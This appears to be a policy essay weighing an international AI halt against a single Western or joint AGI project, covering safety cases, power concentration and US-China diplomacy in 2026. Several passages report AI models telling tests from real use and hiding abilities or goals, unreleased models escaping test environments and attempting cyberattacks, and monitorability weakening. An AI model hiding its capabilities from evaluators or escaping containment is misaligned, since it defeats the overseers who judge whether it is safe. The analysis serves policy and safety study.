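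The model counts every collapse as a failure and gives both arrangements the same chance of collapse. But a collapsed halt would leave the world with weaker AI than a collapsed project would, so the table probably makes the halt look slightly worse than it is.

### Would a monopoly slow down?

MacAskill's main safety argument for a single project is that a developer with no close rivals can pause without being overtaken. He thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time, while AI was rapidly improving itself, could be hugely valuable. Forethought's plan would also let the project develop less dangerous uses first and ban some uses. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could have one set of rules for when to stop. Competing companies each have their own rules, and in 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a less careful developer got ahead.

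A single project could also be safer because it would take a dangerous step only once. Suppose three companies each take a step that has a 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the total risk is about 14 per cent. A single project would be safer even if its own step carried twice the risk, or 10 per cent.

That holds only for mistakes nobody else could contain. If any one careful developer could correct the others' mistakes, disaster would require all three to fail, a 1 in 8,000 chance. A monopoly would then be a single point of failure. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a common expectation that one AI will come to dominate and that its initial values will then almost entirely determine the future. If that AI's developers had made a mistake about its values, no other powerful AI could correct it.

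Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises several other doubts. Teams inside a single project might still compete. Rivalry between companies can also improve safety by giving them a reason to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, so it might not gain the lead it would need to pause. Perhaps most importantly, if governments set up the project to beat China, their leaders would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a large lead.

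That last objection applies strongly to a project of the United States and its allies, and much less to one that included China. But the rivalry would continue inside a project that included both sides. Each government would want its own scientists close to the most important work, and a member that expected to gain most from the next model would be slow to agree that the model was too dangerous.

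MacAskill himself lists poor decisions and bureaucracy among his main hesitations. If the project had no outside rivals, slowness would be less of a problem, as long as it delayed the next model. But it would be very dangerous if officials needed several governments' consent to stop a training run. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether permission is required to continue training or to stop it.

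### Knowing when to stop

The safety features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes put most of that burden on those who want to continue. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so it couldn't manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

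The technical team would also have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. It would have to do this before and after pretraining, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before giving the model more access to data, computers or other systems. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. American nuclear regulators similarly require designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

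Staff would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor. In 2025, that factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If a project's next run used ten times the effective compute of its last, it would pass three reporting points with OpenAI's factor but only one with Google DeepMind's. MacAskill's plan involves large jumps in compute, so it would need the smaller factor.

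In Hastings-Woodhouse's American project, the president could also order a stop. The members of an international project would have to decide which of their leaders had that power. Giving it to each leader would be safest, though a member could then stop the project to win an unrelated dispute.

She admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Strictly following her rule might therefore have much the same effect as a halt for years. But the project would already have the strongest models, a trained staff and enough computing power to resume within days, so its leaders would be under constant pressure to accept a weaker safety case.

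A safety case also requires evidence about how a model behaves, and that evidence is becoming harder to get. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. Hastings-Woodhouse also points to evidence that models can tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognised a test might hide dangerous abilities or its real goals, so passing the test is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

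This shows that a project could pass its own checkpoints without knowing whether it was safe to continue, although it doesn't show that current models are hiding dangerous plans. A halt is less exposed to this problem because inspectors can measure compute before a run starts, without interpreting the finished model's behaviour.

### Who would control the project?

If the project did solve alignment, it would matter a great deal whose wishes its AI followed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's governing board would choose the AI's values and settle any dispute about what they meant. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might soon control systems that could run almost the whole economy, build an army and prevent anyone else from building a rival. Other governments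 would then regain power only if the board chose to give it back.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders. A private company would be the least likely to get that far, because its government could notice and take over the company. Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for several terms of MacAskill's plan, including its interim agreement and its benefits for countries outside the project.

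MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition would restrain its strongest member. First, each government would fear being dominated by the others and would demand safeguards. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 per cent chance of wanting to be a dictator, a project run by one of them would have a 10 per cent risk of being led by someone who did. The chance that a majority of the nine wanted to be dictators would be less than 0.1 per cent.

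But under MacAskill's weighted voting, the United States alone could win any ordinary decision, so the calculation applies only to decisions that need other founders' agreement. Leaders are not independent either, since the same political movements often spread through several democracies at once.

A coalition would also be harder for outsiders to restrain. If a single country were about to dominate the world, others might threaten war or cut off its supply of chip machinery. A group of allies would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer strong countries to oppose it. Most of the restraint would therefore have to come from the coalition's own members.

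nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. These are mostly gut estimates, but the routes are informative. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while routes with only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent. One of the two largest is a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. A project that hired one company and gave its host most of the votes would bring exactly those two together, under the eyes of partners who might or might not be able to stop them.

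In a 2024 Forethought note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson guess that merging Western AGI projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With fewer independent experts, someone could more easily make an AI secretly loyal to one person. A merged project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could reverse that policy, whereas competing companies have to sell good models to survive. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could ease much of the concern, and in *AI 2040*, dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. MacAskill's coalition would have more checks than a purely American project, though probably fewer than several independent developers.

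### Surveillance under a halt

Nobody would control a superintelligence under a halt, but governments would gain new powers over chips and the people who know how to use them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, which include centralising computing, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. An authoritarian government could, for example, use a register of AI researchers to find critics or keep people from leaving.

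They reply that the present course is much more dangerous. A private company might build an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, having several countries supervise them, and making their use public.

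This reply is strong if the alternative is a race to superintelligence or an exclusive project, which would need much the same surveillance to find rivals and would also end with a superintelligence. It is much weaker for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon. The powers might also have to extend to ever smaller computers if the research ban failed.

### If institutions set the pace

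Some researchers doubt that AI will transform society as fast as both plans assume. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will adapt much more slowly. AI may help discover drugs, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They expect capable models to stay widely available, so they want a range of defences, including alignment. The most neglected of these defences is resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

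They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but their first tests suggest that it can't yet do so unaided. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that frontier agents produced. The tests covered long, open-ended research, where AI is weakest. AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, and these include some work on improving AI, such as making training cheaper.

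If Kapoor and colleagues are right about institutions, society might lose fairly little in the first years of a halt, because companies and hospitals would still be learning to use the models they already had. It would lose more as they caught up and needed better ones. Governments would meanwhile be policing research to prevent something that was not about to happen, and the halt would do little about criminals who misused existing models.

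An exclusive project would probably be the worse choice. Its members might spend a trillion dollars or more on a model whose benefits would arrive slowly, and they would turn an ordinary, competitive industry into a monopoly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that keeping AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but worsens the risks they consider more likely, such as companies using AI to increase inequality. Making models openly available would have the opposite effects. They call this tension inescapable, so a compromise between the two approaches could fail to address either set of risks.

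Scher and colleagues answer that resilience would not be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defenders could eventually win, as with security flaws in important software, attackers might exploit the flaws before defenders fix them. This is a good argument for limiting the most dangerous abilities, but resilience would still be very useful, especially as neither a halt nor a single project would remove the models people already have.

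Better reporting by developers and stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease would be worthwhile on either view. Governments could start with these measures and impose a halt or a monopoly only once AI was clearly speeding up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues' tests are an attempt to give early warning of this. But as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so evidence that would convince sceptics might arrive too late to act on.

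## What the United States, China and other states would accept

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed that their governments would talk regularly about AI and warn each other of serious incidents, but they set no limits on its development. Neither government seems ready to sign a treaty halting development or to join the other in a shared project. Their reasons differ, so different events or offers might change each government's mind.

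### What the summits produced

In May, the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The last official dialogue was in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Officials discussed AI again just before the September summit, when the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

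Trump ruled out anything more ambitious on the day the summit opened. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and saying that China felt the same. But The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards at the meeting.

Both governments then published lists of results. AI is seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The item covers a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), includes the same two measures. According to the fact sheet, both leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",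 but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. These details matter because a warning that a model had escaped from a laboratory would also reveal how capable the model was, which gives each government a reason to report as little as possible.

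It is unclear whether officials held the November exchange as planned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the pre-summit talks, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the talks were still due, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention a session of the dialogue (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

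Bessent did report one new result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese account contains only Xi's more general remark that AI must stay under human control. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would be broader. But it restricts only how armed forces use AI, so companies could build superintelligence without violating it.

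CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups. That assessment seems right, because secure channels between officials are among the first steps that Scher and colleagues propose. The agreement lacks their next steps, which are a yearly report on each country's most consequential AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Advance notice would give a government time to object to a training run, which it can't get from a channel for reporting incidents that have already happened.

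### Preferences and fears

The table sets out what the main groups of states would probably want. The entries for the smaller states are inferences from their interests.

| | Main strength | Main fear | Would prefer | Might tolerate | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The frontier companies and most computing power | Losing its lead, or foreign control of its companies | Competition, with an incident channel | Common rules that preserve its lead; a project of allies that it controls | A halt; a project with China |
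| China | The closest rival models, and a large industrial base | Permanent second place | Common rules and fewer chip controls | A halt that lets it catch up | A halt that freezes the American lead; a project of American allies |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips | Losing Chinese customers or American protection | Rules that both great powers accept | A project in which they can block decisions | A halt that ruins their chip industries without compensation |
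| Taiwan | The most advanced chip factories | A Chinese attack, or a bargain at its expense | Strong demand for its chips and American protection | Inspections arranged through the United States | A project that gives China control over its factories |
| Most other states | Votes at the United Nations, and large markets | Missing the benefits and suffering from others' accidents | A UN framework with access to AI | A halt or a project that shares its benefits | Permanent exclusion from AI |

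### The American position

Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. Bessent thinks the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. At the November summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, Trump again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

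These statements rule out a halt for now. It is less clear that they rule out a project among allies on the terms MacAskill describes, which would secure American dominance while other countries shared the cost. But the United States would need the agreement of five other founders for any major decision, and an official who rejects "a globalist scheme of control", in Kratsios's words, would probably object to that requirement too.

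A president who changed his mind would have to choose between a treaty and an executive agreement. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. An executive agreement doesn't need that vote, but a later president can usually leave it just as easily, as Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether an agreement that Trump signed would survive after he leaves office in January 2029. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may make domestic rules for AI companies more likely, but Congress can't negotiate with China on the president's behalf.

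American officials are more flexible about dangers that can be addressed without anyone slowing down. In Shenzhen, Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" as well as on farm products and energy. The administration might therefore accept common standards for testing models or guarding them against theft, as long as American companies could keep building stronger ones.

### The Chinese position

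Xi has been more willing than Trump to speak about the dangers of AI. In Shenzhen, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks. But a government can call for human control of AI without promising to slow its own developers. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI where it was may therefore be roughly accurate about limits.

The Chinese government also has reasons for holding talks on AI that have little to do with the technology. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials seemed to treat the earlier dialogue as a way to stabilise relations, somewhat like past talks on climate. The American side ran it through the National Security Council and the State Department to manage particular risks. China's enthusiasm for dialogue is therefore weak evidence that it would accept inspectors.

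The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China each a veto in the council, even though China has much less computing power. That should appeal to China. MacAskill's project lacks that appeal, because China would join later and hold at most 23 per cent of the equity in an organisation dominated by the United States. A joint project founded on equal terms would suit China much better, but no American official has offered one.

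China is building its own network of partners. In 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and in July 2026, according to Asia Times, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Such arrangements could bring China customers and votes at the United Nations without limiting what its companies build.

### Could trade pressure bring China to a deal?

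In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that to reach a deal that binds both countries, the United States must be prepared to threaten to slow China's AI development. The most obvious way to do that is to restrict China's access to chips.

To see how such a threat might work, suppose Chinese leaders value catching up with the United States at 10 and falling permanently behind at 0. If they think they have a 50 per cent chance of catching up, racing is worth 5 to them, and they will accept a halt only if it is worth more than 5.

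| Terms of the halt | Value to China | China accepts if its chance of catching up is below |
|---|---|---|
| China stays second, and the trade restrictions continue | 3 | 30% |
| China stays second, and the trade restrictions end | 4 | 40% |
| China gets a way to catch up | 6 | 60% |

With a 50 per cent chance of winning the race, China would accept only the terms that let it catch up. If throttling reduced that chance to 35 per cent, racing would be worth 3.5, and China would also accept second place in return for an end to the restrictions. It would still refuse second place if it expected the restrictions to continue, so the threat of throttling can work only if American officials can convincingly promise to end it.

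Fear of catastrophe could have a similar effect. Suppose Chinese leaders thought the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster worth 0, and otherwise gave them even odds of catching up. Racing would then be worth 4 to them instead of 5, and they would be indifferent between racing and accepting second place without restrictions.

The United States already restricts China's access to chips, but it isn't offering to stop in exchange for limits on AI. The most advanced chip that Nvidia may sell to China is the H200, and it needs a licence to do so. In mid-November, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the rules, including for chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. That would make the talks easier to hold, but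 it would leave the United States without its main leverage.

It is also uncertain how much leverage remains. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips while they try to build their own supply. He thinks they are many years behind, but a threat to withhold chips they are barely buying has little force. Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times. Stricter enforcement might be more effective than new rules, since smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's computing power.

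China could retaliate as well. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts, and it used export controls on them against the United States in 2025. A trade truce now restrains both countries, but it lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two leaders could extend it in mid-December, when they expect to meet in Miami. If throttling works, it will also make American officials more confident of winning, and they may then see less reason to stop.

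The alternative is to offer China a way to catch up, which would require large American concessions. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's computing power and China about 15, according to the figures quoted earlier. If the two countries added new chips in equal numbers, their combined stock would have to double before China had half as much computing power as the United States. With today's world total set at 100 units, China would then have 60 and the United States 120. A halt that froze chip production would rule this out, and an American president who gave China existing chips instead would face strong opposition at home.

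Goldstein and Salib are probably right that being in second place is a serious obstacle, but their remedy would require an American government willing to trade away some of its restrictions. The current government treats those restrictions mainly as a way to stay ahead.

Others think the two countries should stop trying to settle which of them comes first. Xiao argues that they can cooperate in practical ways while competing. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on cyberattacks, AI that helps people make weapons, and unreliable AI, without negotiating arms control. They want each side to send both senior officials and real technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

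This approach is meant to make the race safer while letting it continue. It is much closer to what both governments have agreed to, and it could prevent some accidents, but developers would still have a competitive reason to continue after a model failed a test.

Wagman thinks inspections and penalties can take the place of trust. Good inspections might well persuade China that the United States was complying, but China could still refuse an agreement because it would keep China in second place.

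### The countries that make the chips

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do more than any other states except the United States and China to make either arrangement work. A halt requires inspectors to track chips from the factory, and an exclusive project requires its members to withhold chips from rivals.

The Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some of the cost of restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines there since 2019, and Japan introduced export controls on 23 kinds of equipment in 2023. Both countries still earn money from selling China less advanced equipment, and they have reason to fear Chinese retaliation. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in 2025, China blocked exports of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries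 ran short of parts. South Korea is also exposed, because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory-chip factories in China.

The suppliers also face pressure from the United States. Fudan University describes a bill on aligning allies' technology controls that has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If the suppliers have to restrict their sales anyway, they may prefer to do so as part of a project that gives them something in return.

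MacAskill's plan would give the supplier countries a small share of the profits but considerable power to block decisions. If the final treaty keeps the rule that six founders must agree to a major decision, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could block one with only Germany's support. Together, the suppliers could therefore be a fairly strong check on the United States. A halt would threaten some of their most profitable sales, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would give them less influence because its council starts with only the United States and China. They might still prefer a halt if the United States and China both signed, since they would no longer have to choose between the two.

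Taiwan has more to fear from any bargain between the United States and China. Its chip factories give other countries a reason to protect it, and that reason would weaken if a halt reduced demand for AI chips. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI and warned Trump about Taiwan in the same conversation, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Taiwan's government could reasonably worry that a future American president would trade concessions over the island for limits on Chinese AI.

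Taiwan's disputed status need not keep inspectors out. Taiwan does not belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency has inspected nuclear sites there for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States. Governments could arrange chip factory inspections in a similar way.

### Everyone else

Most other countries have no frontier AI company. Under a halt, they would give up the future benefits of stronger models, but their existing industry would suffer little and they would be less exposed to accidents in American and Chinese laboratories. Many would support a halt if the United States and China both did. They would also want chips for hospitals, farms and schools, so a treaty that denied them these chips would lose their support.

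Other states' attitude to a shared project would depend on what they received from it. Under MacAskill's terms, a country in good standing would share the benefits but have no real say in how the project developed its models. A small country might accept that as better than nothing. Larger countries, such as India and Brazil, would have more reason to object that a few rich democracies had appointed themselves to decide everyone's future. They could also bargain with China, which is already looking for AI partners.

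None of these governments can stop the main race alone. A government that refused to join an agreement could still weaken it by giving companies somewhere to move, but only if the companies could also get large numbers of chips there.

### Signs of movement

Five statements, most of them recent, suggest that support for some kind of limit is growing. Only one, OpenAI's from 2023, mentions a shared project, and two do not directly support either a shared project or a treaty.

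| Statement | What it calls for | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' calls for pacing, September 2026 | Slower frontier development | Common rules |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2023 | An international inspection body, plus either limits on progress or a joint project | A treaty or a project |
| The essay in Qiushi, November 2026 | Attention to the danger of losing control | Neither directly |
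| António Guterres's call, November 2026 | A global framework within a year | A treaty, probably a loose one |
| The Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing and shared alerts | Neither |

Goldstein and Salib note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slowdown within a few days of one another, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. These calls matter because the companies would otherwise be the most powerful opponents of a limit. However, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants rules that let several companies continue, and none of the three leaders can commit a government.

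OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, proposing an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI efforts, require audits and restrict how developers use their models. To coordinate development, governments could either create a shared project that many existing efforts would join or agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, which is close to what people now call pacing. But the proposal is more than three years old, and OpenAI has kept racing since. It shows that the idea was respectable among developers well before 2026, so it is poor evidence that positions have shifted recently.

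The Chinese essay may be the most informative sign because it appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party leaders may be preparing officials to take the danger seriously. But one essay falls far short of a negotiating position, and China could use the same warning to argue for limits on American companies, which are ahead.

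Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His office can gather governments and give smaller states a voice, but it can't make the United States take part, and Kratsios has already rejected the kind of body Guterres wants. A framework without the United States would not cover most of the world's frontier development.

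The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the least to do with either a treaty or a shared project. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the United States nor China signed. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories' promise to share alerts about serious incidents might still help governments learn of one that the United States and China preferred to keep secret.

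### Before and after a serious incident

A serious AI incident could make an agreement more likely, but that would depend largely on who seemed to have caused it. The next table gives rough judgments for two cases. In the first, an accident, a developer loses control of a model that then kills many people or does enormous damage, and both governments accept that nobody intended it. In the second, an attack, one government believes the other used AI against it.

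| | Now | After an accident | After a suspected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that halts development | Very unlikely | Possible, probably beginning as a temporary stop | Very unlikely |
| Looser common rules | Unlikely | The most likely agreement | Unlikely at first |
| Project of the United States and its allies | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Project that includes China | Extremely unlikely | Very unlikely | Almost impossible |

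A treaty is unlikely at present because the United States doesn't want limits and China doesn't want to stay second. Looser rules have a better chance, since they could begin with the exchange of testing methods that both governments have discussed. They would still have to restrict development to count as a response to the race. For comparison, Plan A puts the chance of something like its managed slowdown at 5 to 20 per cent, over a period of years in which an incident might occur.

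A project of allies would not require Chinese consent, but the American government would have to give foreign governments some power over its most valuable companies at a time when it thinks it can win without allied help. The same objection would apply much more strongly to a project that included China. In the month of the Shenzhen summit, American officials were tightening chip controls, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. The same officials seem very unlikely to agree to share model weights with Chinese scientists.

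An accident would change these calculations by making the danger believable. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state becomes open to mutual restraint once it thinks losing control would be clearly worse than losing the race. Two precedents suggest that governments can agree on modest measures quickly after a scare. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow within eight months and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986.

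In both cases, governments improved communication or restricted one dangerous activity, but did not place the whole technology under joint ownership. An AI accident would probably have a similar result, starting with a definition of the incidents each side must report. Governments might also pause large training runs, because they could order a pause within days. A shared project would take years to set up, and the sense of emergency might have passed by then.

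Even a terrible demonstration of AI's dangers may not persuade governments to reach an agreement. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on the control of atomic energy in 1946. The AI incidents of 2026, which were far less serious, moved several company leaders to ask for a slowdown, but Trump still wanted to leave AI where it was. Governments might also draw different lessons from an accident. If an American model caused it, Chinese officials might demand that American companies stop first, while American officials might worry that China would use a pause to overtake them.

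A suspected attack would probably push the two countries further apart. American leaders could conclude that they needed a larger lead, and allies who felt threatened might offer chips, money and data centres in return for protection. A project without China becomes plausible under these conditions, but this is also when it would be most likely to intensify the race. The incident channel could help if it let China show quickly that a model had acted without orders, or that criminals had stolen it. For that to work, the two governments would need to have agreed in advance what evidence to share and who would answer the call.
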